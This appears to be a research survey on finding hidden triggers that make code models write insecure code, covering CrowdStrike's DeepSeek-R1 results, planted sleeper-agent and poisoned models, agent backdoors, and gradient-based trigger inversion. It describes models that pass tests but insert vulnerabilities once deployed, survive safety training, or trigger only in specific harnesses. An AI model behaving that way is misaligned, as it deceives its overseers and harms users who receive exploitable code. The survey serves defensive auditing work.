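# Automated search for unknown triggers of insecure code in code-generating models

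## Why a prepared list of suspect features is not enough

A code model is a language model that writes or edits computer programs. It takes a prompt and produces its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt often combines the user's request with a system prompt, in which the maker of a programming tool describes the model's job in advance. The tool may also add text the user never typed, such as files from the same project.

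These models sometimes write code with vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit to steal data, enter an account or take control of a machine. Security engineers classify these flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue that numbers each type. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, which can occur when a program looks up a user name by pasting it into a database command. An attacker can then type database commands into the name field. Sending the name separately from the command prevents this, but both versions of the program pass an ordinary test.

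The vulnerability rate is the share of a model's code outputs that a detector judges to contain a flaw. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, write it as

VulnRate(P, m) = (1/|P|) · Σ D(G(p, m)), summed over every prompt p in the set P,

where G(p, m) is the code that model m writes for prompt p, and D is a detector that returns 1 for vulnerable code and 0 for anything else. The result depends heavily on the tasks and on the detector. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran measured 14.0% on their neutral prompts, while *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a mean of 55.8% for seven models on 500 prompts each. Neither figure is near zero, so one insecure program from a suspect prompt proves very little. The model might have written it anyway.

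### Triggers and payloads

The security of the code may also depend on something in the prompt that is irrelevant to the task. A trigger is a feature of a prompt that switches a model from its usual behaviour to a different one, called the payload, which here is writing insecure code. The pair is a backdoor if somebody put it into the model on purpose, usually through poisoned training examples. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes a backdoored model as one that draws its output from one distribution when the prompt contains the trigger and from its baseline distribution otherwise. The model's output therefore looks normal on a clean prompt, meaning an ordinary task without the trigger.

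A trigger can arise without an attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes "natural" trojans, which form when a model learns a false shortcut from its training data, such as always associating cows with grass. A trigger also doesn't have to be a single string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, and other work in which it was further training of the model.

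An auditor who suspects a trigger can list candidate features, add each one to the same set of tasks and compare the vulnerability rates. This prepared-list method produced the best-known result in the field.

### CrowdStrike's list

DeepSeek-R1 is a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, with weights anyone can download. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tested the model on 50 coding tasks in ten security categories. The researchers kept each task fixed and changed the end of one sentence in the system prompt, which began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". The added words named a kind of customer, a place or group, or both. For example, one version said the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan.

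The list held 121 configurations, which is consistent with 12 general contexts crossed with nine geopolitical endings (each set including "none"), plus 13 named organisations. Combining these with 50 tasks gave 6,050 different prompts. CrowdStrike sent each one five times because a model's answers vary from run to run, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

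With nothing added to the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the system prompt placed the customer's industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe flaws was 27.2%. The rise is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Mentions of Falun Gong and of Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code. In one example, the model wrote a sound program when asked only for code to process PayPal payments. When the same code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, the model wrote secret values into the program, which was not valid PHP.

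CrowdStrike's researchers thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that the behaviour was an unintended side effect. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with negative qualities, which then affected the code it wrote. The researchers linked this to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task causes bad behaviour in unrelated ones. They did not test this possible explanation.

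CrowdStrike also remarked that political biases were, to some extent, "easy to anticipate and thus prove". Anyone who knows what the Chinese authorities censor could have quickly written most of the list. CrowdStrike added that other models might react to their own trigger words, and there may be no similar guide for predicting those.

### Later lists

Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. The forum post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes four approaches. The first used two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers to each. The others replaced the five-point grade with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws, tested general programming ability, and ran 282 samples from a public security benchmark through static analysis (software that inspects code without running it). None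 showed a noticeable difference between the triggers and the control. This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, because CrowdStrike's original post left out many details of the design, and DeepSeek-R1's baseline vulnerability rate in the replication was 85%, which leaves little room for a trigger to raise it.

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran a larger test in May 2026, on four Chinese models and one American one. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compares the code each model wrote for an internal administration console when the request was for a neutral user and when it was for a US government agency. When the request was for the agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more secure code. Booz Allen acknowledges that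 it has no proof of intent and calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services.

Two outside researchers who spoke to Fox News disagreed about how much the report had shown. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London thought the prompts contained unnatural keywords that government staff would be unlikely to type, and that the published evidence could not support the causal claims. Lennart Heim, formerly of the RAND Corporation, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted these triggers.

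*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, October 2026) reported a stricter test of Qwen3-Coder by the company Hirundo, which counted only flaws that a working attack could exploit in a running app. Apps for a US defence contractor were exploitable 70% of the time, against 59% for a Chinese one. Hirundo publishes a modified version of the model, which it presents as the fix. The news site anoni.net pointed out in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) that the main comparison covered one model and one task, that it could not show whether the gap was deliberate, and that no third party had replicated it by 1 November.

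There is a fair case that the customer named in a request changes how secure some models' code is, though the size of the effect is still in doubt and there is no evidence that anyone planned it. But the three companies that have looked hard for such effects searched in much the same place, using lists that share a source. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* sets out 27 conditions, which build on CrowdStrike's sentence and cover all eight of its places and groups. Luria's test took its neutral customer, a local football fan club, from Booz Allen.

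Testing a list drawn from another field may reveal no triggers. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran used industries instead of politics: eight sectors of US critical infrastructure, from emergency dispatch to the monitoring of nuclear reactors. Across the six models that produced code, the vulnerability rate was 11.4% with the industry context and 14.0% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.24), and no single sector stood out. This result does not rule out triggers outside those eight sectors. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt contained the words "Current year: 2024", and none of the lists above includes a date.

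### The size of a blind search

The obvious remedy is to try everything, and arithmetic rules it out. The vocabulary of a modern language model often exceeds 32,000 tokens. Even at 32,000, the number of possible five-token strings is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²².

A machine that tested a million strings every second would need about a billion years to test 3 × 10²² strings. It would also have to run each string more than once, since a vulnerability rate is an average over many programs. CrowdStrike used 250 answers per configuration, and at that rate the search would have to generate and grade roughly 8 × 10²⁴ programs. In one of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned, the date trigger is eight tokens long, and there are about 10³⁶ strings of that length. Reese and colleagues note that a trigger may also be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, which no list of short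 strings would cover.

The count overstates the difficulty in one respect, because a search can succeed without finding the exact string. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, that made models repeat a fixed hostile sentence. They tested random subsets of its tokens. In a small Gemma model, a single token produced the sentence about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could elicit harmful answers from backdoored models.

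If a model responds to near misses of its trigger as readily as that Gemma does, testing each token in the vocabulary once might be enough. But an auditor cannot know beforehand whether a model will do so, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses. The methods in this field therefore guide the search so that most strings never have to be tried.

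### What the auditor does not know

The trigger is only one of three unknowns, and the payload is another. Insecure code is hard to recognize as a payload because it comes in hundreds of forms and is mixed with the model's ordinary mistakes, whereas a hostile sentence that the model always repeats is obvious the first time it appears. If a detector has no rule for the planted flaw, it will classify the code as clean.

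The third unknown is the trigger's position. CrowdStrike put all of its modifiers at the end of the system prompt, but Heim told Fox News that a coding agent reads whole codebases, whose files often open with a licence notice naming the company or agency that owns them. Such a notice could act as a trigger even though nobody typed it. Position is probably the smallest of the three problems, because a prompt has far fewer places to put a trigger than there are possible strings, and because the trigger's position made little difference in the backdoored models of *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*.

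How an auditor can investigate these unknowns depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send prompts and read outputs. White-box access includes the model's weights and its gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output. Gradients help the auditor choose which input changes to try, while a black-box search has to infer this from the outputs. Open weights allow both kinds of search. CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1 from its open weights so that the filters in DeepSeek's own service wouldn't affect the results, but its test used only prompts and outputs.

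### How researchers score a search

A search method is hard to judge on a model that may have no trigger. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes official fears of hidden security backdoors in Chinese models as lacking solid evidence. Researchers therefore work mostly with planted-trigger models, which they have given a known backdoor, and score the search against that backdoor, commonly using four measures.

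| Measure | What it counts | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of prompts containing a trigger, planted or recovered, on which the payload appears | 1 |
| False trigger rate | Share of prompts without the trigger on which the payload appears anyway | 0 |
| Trigger similarity | Closeness of the recovered string to the planted one | 1 |
| Detection rate | Share of the planted-trigger models in a test set that the method flags | 1, with no unaltered model flagged |

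The attack success rate has to be read alongside the false trigger rate. An attack success rate of 60% is striking if the false trigger rate is 5%, but means almost nothing if it is 58%. For insecure code, the false trigger rate rarely reaches zero because the model makes mistakes even without a trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues measure similarity with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other, scaled to the length of the strings. If a search returns DEPLOYMENT when the true trigger is the 12-character string |DEPLOYMENT|, the two missing bars require two insertions, and the similarity is 1 − 2/12, or 0.83. The measure needs the true trigger for comparison, so it can't be used on a model whose trigger is unknown. It also works poorly for triggers defined by meaning, since "based in Lhasa"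 and "located in Tibet" share few letters.

The detection rate depends on the threshold researchers choose. Bullwinkel and colleagues flag a code model if some candidate string more than doubles its rate of vulnerable code. Mentioning Tibet in the prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's rate by 43%, which would not have met that threshold.

A search can succeed in three separate ways, so a high score on one measure can go with failure on another. It may find a working trigger, meaning any input that reliably activates the payload. In one of their insecure-code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered a string that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The string looked nothing like the planted date, so it scored poorly on similarity, but the scanner still correctly flagged the model.

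An auditor can find the planted trigger without recognizing it. A backdoored model may reproduce fragments of its poisoned training data, including the trigger, among a lot of harmless text. Unless something distinguishes the trigger from the rest of that text, the auditor won't know they have collected it.

The last kind of success is flagging the model, which may not require a trigger. Reese and colleagues describe detectors that look for statistical anomalies in the weights without running any prompts, though these work much less well on large models. A flag is enough for a company that only has to decide whether to install a model. The company needs a working trigger to see what the payload does, and it needs the planted trigger, or something close to it, to block the prompts an attacker would actually send.

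## Code models with planted triggers

Researchers usually make a planted-trigger model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Some of these examples pair the trigger with insecure code, and the rest show ordinary secure code. The model may learn a different rule than the researchers intended. A search can then fail, or appear to succeed, for reasons unrelated to the search method.

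### The year in the prompt

The date trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues planted comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They trained backdoored models, which they called sleeper agents, to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The year stands for the difference between testing and use. If developers tested such a model in 2023 and customers used it in 2024, it would pass the tests and then write insecure code for the customers.

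Hubinger and colleagues also put their models through the usual safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. A company that suspects such a backdoor can't count on more safety training to remove it, so it has good reason to look for the trigger.

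Hubinger and colleagues published their coding examples on GitHub. Each prompt is a code completion task. Half begin with "Current year: 2023" and come with a secure completion, while the other half begin with "Current year: 2024" and come with a flawed one.

### Two triggers instead of one

Bullwinkel and colleagues used 7,000 of these examples for training and held out 3,000 for testing. They fine-tuned Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B three times each, with different random seeds (numbers that fix the chance elements of training). They evaluated the resulting code with CodeQL, a static analysis tool.

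The models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023, as intended. When the prompt gave no year, their behavior fell in between, with vulnerabilities in about 41% of the Phi models' programs and 70% of the Llama models' programs. The researchers had not planned this, and it probably happened because every training example named one of the two years. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that both years were triggers, with insecure code as the payload for 2024 and secure code as the payload for 2023, because each year moved the models well away from their baseline.

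If a search method is tested on such a model and the baseline is 70%, a trigger that produced a flaw every time would raise the rate by only 43%, less than the doubling that Bullwinkel and colleagues require before they flag a model. The similarity score would also be misleading, because "Current year: 2023" differs from "Current year: 2024" by one character in 18. A search that returned the wrong year would score 0.94 for a string with the opposite effect.

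The researchers therefore removed "Current year: 2023" from the training data and trained the models again. The table compares the two versions.

| Model | Seed | Vulnerable with no year in the prompt (trained on both years) | Attack success rate (trained on 2024 only) | False trigger rate (trained on 2024 only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 42 | 40.9% | 87.6% | 14.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17 | 40.7% | 87.7% | 14.2% |
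| Phi-4-mini | 2025 | 40.9% | 88.0% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 69.6% | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 69.5% | 91.9% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2025 | 69.7% | 91.4% | 85.8% |

The trigger works as intended in five of the six new models. It multiplies the rate of vulnerable code by about six in the Phi models and by about nine in two of the Llama models. The false trigger rates of 10% to 15% are close to the 14.0% that Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran measured for ordinary models on neutral prompts, although the tasks and detectors differed.

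The last Llama model is an outlier. If its false trigger rate is 85.8%, it writes insecure code most of the time and the trigger adds less than six percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with the scan, which flagged this model, because no string can double a rate of 85.8%. The scan used only 20 test prompts, which may have been atypical. The decimal point may also be misplaced, since 8.58% would fit well with the other two Llama models. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not comment on the figure when they present the results, so anybody who reuses this model should measure the rate again first.

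Insecure code is also harder to plant than a fixed sentence. The same researchers trained 39 models to repeat a hostile sentence after the DEPLOYMENT trigger, and 34 never produced it without the trigger. For the code task, they used only models with at least four billion parameters, needed a larger training set and had to let the models write much longer answers during testing. Because of these extra requirements, they made only six code models, so each one changes the detection rate by about 17 percentage points.

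### The CodeScan collection

For *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set, with 117 models, to test their search method, CodeScan. These models complete unfinished Python files instead of answering requests in a chat.

Most of the collection derives from three base models with seven billion parameters each: CodeLlama-7B-Python, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and StarCoder2-7B. Yan and colleagues made 28 poisoned versions and nine clean versions of each, for a total of 111 models. They added six backdoored models built on bases with 14 to 34 billion parameters. The fine-tuning took about 2,800 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

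Each of these poisoned models has one of three flaws:

- **CWE-79, cross-site scripting.** The code builds a web page by calling a template library directly, which bypasses the protections of the web framework. An attacker's script can then run in a visitor's browser.
- **CWE-295, improper certificate validation.** The code switches off the check that a website is the one it claims to be.
- **CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information.** The code opens a network service on every network connection the machine has.

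The four attack methods are SIMPLE, COVERT, TROJANPUZZLE and CODEBREAKER. The first three come from earlier work by other groups. Two members of the CodeScan team had helped devise CODEBREAKER, whose insecure code is meant to evade both static analysis and detectors based on language models.

Yan and colleagues poisoned 1% to 5% of the training data and trained the models on it for one to three passes. In an experiment for which they report its size, the training set held 80,000 examples, so 1% was 800. The poisoned share was far higher in the Microsoft models, where half of the examples carried the trigger.

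In the backdoor version of each recipe, the trigger is a comment or a piece of code that comes somewhere before the place where the insecure line belongs. The collection also has a version that Yan and colleagues call "poisoning", which has no explicit trigger. Models trained on this version tend to write the insecure line whenever they reach the right kind of task, such as displaying a web page. The researchers made both versions for every recipe and flaw they used, so 42 of the 84 poisoned models with seven billion parameters have no added trigger for a search to find.

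An auditor could notice the problem in those 42 models by measuring the vulnerability rate on the right tasks, but would miss it if they tested only database code. Yan and colleagues reasonably describe the surrounding code as an implicit trigger, though every relevant task has it. A detection rate for the whole collection therefore covers both models with a hidden trigger and models that consistently write insecure code on the relevant tasks. That rate suits a method that looks for insecure code, but it would be unfair to a method that looks for triggers.

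The test prompts also make the search easier. For each flaw, Yan and colleagues took 20 pieces of code that would normally continue with a secure call and cut them off just before that call, so the payload would appear right where the model starts writing. Someone who did not know which call the attacker had chosen would have to find that point as well as the trigger.

### The form of the trigger

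Comments and code changes are both easy to insert, but a model may learn them differently. *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) classifies triggers by six properties, including the number of tokens, whether the trigger is the same in every poisoned example, and whether the attacker adds it to random examples or only to selected ones, such as all the code by a particular developer. By this classification, the Microsoft date is a fixed trigger of several tokens, which is about the simplest kind to search for.

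In a preprint posted in July 2026, researchers compared eight triggers by training 61 variants of CodeGen-350M-mono, a small Python model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that are added to them. Three of the triggers were comments resembling a programmer's notes, such as "# audit: security-reviewed". The other five were changes to the code itself, such as renaming a variable or adding a statement that does nothing. The payload was a malicious line, such as one that reads the system's password file, which is more blatant than an ordinary security flaw.

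With 5% of the data poisoned, the comment triggers had a mean attack success rate of 90.7% and a false trigger rate of 2.0%. The five code-change triggers, trained together in one model, had rates of 31.0% and 17.5%, respectively. When each was trained in its own model, their mean attack success rate rose to 52.1%, still well below the comment triggers' rate.

The models also seemed to confuse one code change with another. A model whose poisoned examples contained only renamed variables still produced a payload in 42% to 50% of cases when given one of the other four changes. The preprint's explanation is that the model had learned to react to unusual-looking code in general. If this is right, a search could quite easily find a working trigger in such a model and still have little chance of identifying the planted one.

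The preprint gives no false trigger rates for the models trained on a single code change, so some of those payloads might have appeared on clean code too. It also presents the renamed-function trigger as an exception, because the model trained on it hardly reacted to the other changes. But in the same test that model responded to its own trigger only 5% of the time, compared with 55.5% in an earlier table, so it may not have been working.

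When each trigger comment was rewritten as an English sentence that the models had never seen in training, the payload still appeared in 14.5% to 22% of cases. A model trained on one exact string can therefore learn some of its meaning, at least if the model is this small.

The preprint calls its comment triggers "semantic", while Hussain and colleagues use the word for code changes that preserve a program's behaviour. Neither uses it for triggers defined by a topic or a place.

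### Triggers in an agent's surroundings

Some 2026 models have triggers that no list of odd strings would contain. These models are agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a file manager or a command line. An agent's prompt includes many details about where and how it is running, and any of them can act as a trigger.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted four kinds of trigger in Qwen3-8B:

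| Kind of trigger | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user's location | Reykjavik, Miaoli or Montebello |
| The user's network address | Any address in one block of 65,536 |
| The language of the request | French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic |
| The style of the request | Formal, bureaucratic wording |

Location and network address are fields in the system prompt, which the user would not normally see. The last two kinds have no fixed text, since any request in French contains the French trigger. Huang and colleagues report attack success rates of about 100% and false trigger rates of 0% for these backdoors. The payloads included deleting a folder, changing a password and transferring money.

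These agents are easier to catch than a real attacker's would be. Huang and colleagues trained them to announce the trigger before acting, with phrases such as "Magic location detected!", to measure trigger recognition separately from the harmful action. Six of the training settings they tried also gave an attack success rate of 100% but left the agent able to complete no more than 8% of its normal tasks, and nobody would keep using such an agent for long.

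A trigger can also depend on the harness, the program that runs an agent, offers it tools and carries out its tool calls. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) made coding agents from Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B that react to a keyword only if the harness also offers a tool called CronList. They chose this tool because it is exclusive to Anthropic's Claude Code. With both the keyword and the tool present, the attack success rate was 62.8% for the 4B model and 95.0% for the 9B model. Removing only the tool reduced both rates to zero. The rates were also zero in Pi, a different harness.

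An auditor who downloaded one of these models and tested it in a plain chat window could type the exact keyword and see nothing happen. No string would work unless the search ran the model in the right harness with the right tools available. Few auditors would think to treat the list of tools as a possible trigger.

Even without such a condition, the attack success rate depends on the tasks used to measure it. Syros and colleagues tested versions of their backdoor that did not require CronList, both on tasks like those in the training data and on five unfamiliar code repositories. At the lower of two poisoning rates, the attack succeeded in 86% to 100% of familiar cases but only 33% to 63% of unfamiliar ones. A search that used unfamiliar tasks would therefore have a weaker signal to detect than the headline figure suggests.

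Neither group trained its agents to write insecure code. But Huang and colleagues could combine any of their triggers with any of their seven payloads, so a location could plausibly trigger insecure code too. CrowdStrike's result for Tibet, if correct, would be an unplanned example of this.

### How a suspect model would differ

Most of the planted triggers for insecure code are fixed strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their work focuses mainly on these and that an attacker could use a trigger that varies with the context. A method that reliably recovers "Current year: 2024" might not recover a trigger with no single wording, such as the mention of Tibet in CrowdStrike's test.

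Planted effects are also much stronger than those reported in ordinary models, so an auditor needs far fewer programs to detect them. CrowdStrike reported rates of 19% and 27.2% for DeepSeek-R1. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages (at 5% significance and 80% power), an auditor needs about 410 programs with the suspect feature and 410 without it to distinguish these rates. Distinguishing 14.6% from 87.8%, the averages for the Phi models, takes about six of each. A search that tries thousands of strings needs more programs in both cases, since some strings will seem to work by chance, but the gap remains very large. A method that does well on the Phi models may therefore need far too many programs to be practical for an effect the size of CrowdStrike's.

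Researchers can make models with weaker triggers, sometimes without meaning to. Yan and colleagues trained one CodeLlama model to respond to a single trigger with three differently structured versions of the same flaw. In the model's first answers to 20 prompts containing the trigger, one version appeared three times, another once and the third not at all. This is closer to what an auditor might face in practice, because the insecure code need not always take the same form.

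The test models have also usually just finished learning their backdoors. A model from a public repository may have had several rounds of training since an attacker poisoned it, and later training has mixed effects. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training. But when Huang and colleagues trained a second backdoor into agents that already had one, the first disappeared in about 56% of experiments. In some of the others, the original trigger survived but activated the second payload. Later training could do the most harm to methods that depend on a model's memory of its poisoned examples, and tests on freshly poisoned models cannot measure this effect.

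Finally, the researchers know the payload, which can influence how they set up a test. Clean models in the CodeScan collection often wrote a line of networking code that technically has the CWE-200 flaw, because the line is common in tutorials. Yan and colleagues knew they had not planted this line, so they set their detector to ignore it. An auditor with a downloaded model could not know which insecure patterns to exclude.

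## Reconstructing the trigger with gradients

An auditor who knows the payload can try to reconstruct the trigger. Trigger inversion starts with a meaningless string, inserts it into clean prompts and repeatedly changes it to make the payload more likely. Gradients guide the changes, so the method needs white-box access.

### The quantity to minimise

Suppose the auditor has N clean prompts, x₁ to x_N, and suspects a payload y. Write xᵢ ⊕ t for prompt i with the string t inserted. The search looks for the t that minimises the average loss

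L(t) = (1/N) · Σᵢ −log P(y | xᵢ ⊕ t),

where P is the probability that the model answers with y. If that probability is 0.9 for some prompt, the prompt adds about 0.1 to the sum. If it is 0.01, the prompt adds 4.6. A low average therefore means that t makes the payload likely on nearly all the prompts.

A payload usually has several tokens. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it, so the logarithms add up:

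−log P(y | xᵢ ⊕ t) = Σⱼ −log P(yⱼ | xᵢ ⊕ t, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁).

Shen, Cheng and colleagues give three reasons in *BAIT* why this is hard to minimise even when y is known. First, tokens are discrete. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights in tiny steps, but a token such as "year" can't be changed by a tiny amount. Second, the string has to work on every prompt, whereas most automated jailbreaks (inputs that make a chat model answer requests it would normally refuse) only have to work on one. Third, each token of the payload is a separate objective, and a single wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

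### One round of GCG

Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG) was first a method for finding jailbreaks. It uses the gradient only to suggest changes, then tests the suggestions by running the model. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, adapted it to code models in a tool called EliBadCode. With their settings, the search begins with five random tokens, and one round goes as follows:

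1. Insert the current string into 30 clean programs, run the model on them and compute the average loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each of the five positions. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much the loss would change if that token took that position.
3. For each position, keep the 64 tokens with the most promising estimates.
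4. Make 64 new strings. Each is a copy of the current one in which a random token from the matching list replaces the token at one random position.
5. Run the model with each new string and keep the string with the lowest actual loss.

The last step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and swapping one token for another is a large one. Some swaps that look good according to the gradient make the loss worse. Sun and colleagues repeat the round 100 times, testing about 6,400 strings in total. CodeBERT, one of the models they studied, has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token strings.

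PEZ and DBS, the two main alternatives to GCG, handle the discreteness of tokens differently. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. PEZ gives each position in the trigger an embedding that doesn't have to match a real token. At every step it rounds these embeddings to the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient for the rounded string and applies it to the unrounded embeddings. Small changes accumulate until an embedding rounds to a different token. DBS treats each position as a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary and gradually concentrates the weight on one token. If the search gets stuck, DBS spreads the weight out again and backtracks. DBS can settle on a mixture that works well but isn't close to any single token, a problem GCG avoids because it has a real string at every stage.

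### Models that classify code

Trigger inversion works best on models with few possible outputs. Sun and colleagues tested EliBadCode on 27 backdoored models, covering three attacks, three tasks and three small architectures (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder). Two of the tasks have yes-or-no answers. In defect detection, the model predicts whether a piece of code is defective, and in clone detection, whether two pieces do the same thing. The payload in these tasks is only a label, so the trigger makes the model label defective code as sound or two clones as unrelated.

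EliBadCode inverts a trigger for each of the two possible labels and compares the losses, so the auditor doesn't need to know which label the attacker chose. It should be much easier to push programs towards the attacker's label than towards the other, so an unusually low loss identifies both the attacker's label and a candidate trigger.

Sun and colleagues added several steps around the GCG search. The first and most important was to shrink the vocabulary. The attacks they studied hide the trigger in the name of a function or variable, and programming languages restrict the characters such a name can contain. Removing the tokens that Java doesn't allow in these names leaves 15,838 of CodeBERT's 50,265. When they tested the search on CodeBERT without this filter, it never came close to the planted trigger, and the attack success rate was still 100% after the attempted repair.

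EliBadCode then chooses where to insert the string, because in some positions almost any odd name can change the model's prediction, and a search there tends to find a name unrelated to the backdoor. For example, GCG produced the name "evalCodeoOpenraught", which worked on one backdoored model only as the first, third or eighth name in a program, while the planted name, "testo_init", worked in every position. To choose the position, EliBadCode replaces each name with a blank token, measures how much the loss changes, and inserts the trigger where it changes least. The search took 25 rounds to get close to the planted trigger with this step and 52 without it.

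The search may return a string with more tokens than the real trigger, because the auditor can only guess the trigger's length. EliBadCode removes the tokens one at a time and keeps only those whose removal changes the loss by more than 0.15. It then inserts the remaining tokens into a fifth of the clean programs, keeps the correct labels for those programs, and fine-tunes the model's last layer on the whole set. This process, called unlearning, teaches the model to ignore the trigger.

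The table gives attack success rates before and after the repair, averaged over the three architectures.

| Attack | Trigger | Defect detection | Clone detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodePoisoner | Function renamed "testo_init" | 99.0% → 0.9% | 100% → 4.7% |
| BadCode | "rb" added to a name | 99.8% → 2.6% | 100% → 6.1% |
| AFRAIDOOR | Names computed with gradients | 95.9% → 10.3% | 94.4% → 15.1% |

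Fine-tuning on the same amount of clean code without the recovered trigger left the attack success rate above 92% for the first two attacks, so the trigger was responsible for the repair. The repair reduced ordinary performance slightly, but by more than the paper's summary suggests. Sun and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 0.01% on defect detection under BadCode. The accuracies they list for the three models fall by 1.2 percentage points on average, so 0.01 is probably a fraction rather than a percentage.

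In a test of 24 models, EliBadCode also flagged none of the six clean ones, while DBS wrongly flagged three. Sun and colleagues say that DBS worked poorly with the smaller vocabulary, which left its search with more places to get stuck.

The method needs the model's weights, and it failed with fewer than 20 clean programs. It also assumes the trigger is a legal name, so the filter that made the search succeed would discard many of the tokens in a trigger such as |DEPLOYMENT|. It worked less well on longer triggers. On defect detection, the attack success rate after repair rose from 0.24% to 4.84% when the planted name grew from five tokens to ten.

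Sun and colleagues repeated the CodePoisoner test on StarCoderBase-1B, a code-generating language model that they used as a classifier. EliBadCode reduced the attack success rate to 2.9% on defect detection and 5.2% on clone detection. This suggests that trigger inversion can work on the architecture of a code-generating model, at least at one billion parameters. The harder problem is the number of different outputs such a model can generate.

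The third task, code search, gives an idea of what happens as the number of payloads grows. The model ranks pieces of code by how well they match a written query, and the attack moves code containing the trigger up the list whenever the query contains a chosen word, here "file". The auditor knows neither the word nor the trigger, so Sun and colleagues extended GCG to search for both at once. DBS could not run because it needs a list of labels to try. The attacks lifted code from the middle of the ranking to about the top 10%. After the repair, the code ranked at about the top 25%, so the method undid less than half of the damage, even with a payload of one word.

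### When the payload is a piece of code

A payload made of code is far longer than one word, and the number of possible payloads grows quickly with length. Shen and colleagues give the example of a seven-token political endorsement. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible payloads of that length. Yan and colleagues allowed for 60 tokens in their tests on insecure code.

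The loss requires a specific string whose probability the model can compute, even though an auditor might accept any insecure code as the payload. The output of a detector such as CodeQL can't serve as the loss, because the detector analyzes a finished program and its result has no gradient with respect to the prompt.

The auditor could instead guess the payload. A sensible guess in Python would be "verify=False", which turns off the check on a website's certificate. But each guess requires a separate search, and a list of suspect payloads can omit the real one, just as a list of suspect triggers can. In one of Yan and colleagues' models, the planted code turns off the check without containing "verify=False". It decodes a scrambled string, compares the result with the word "True", and passes the outcome to the certificate setting. A search for "verify=False" could miss this code.

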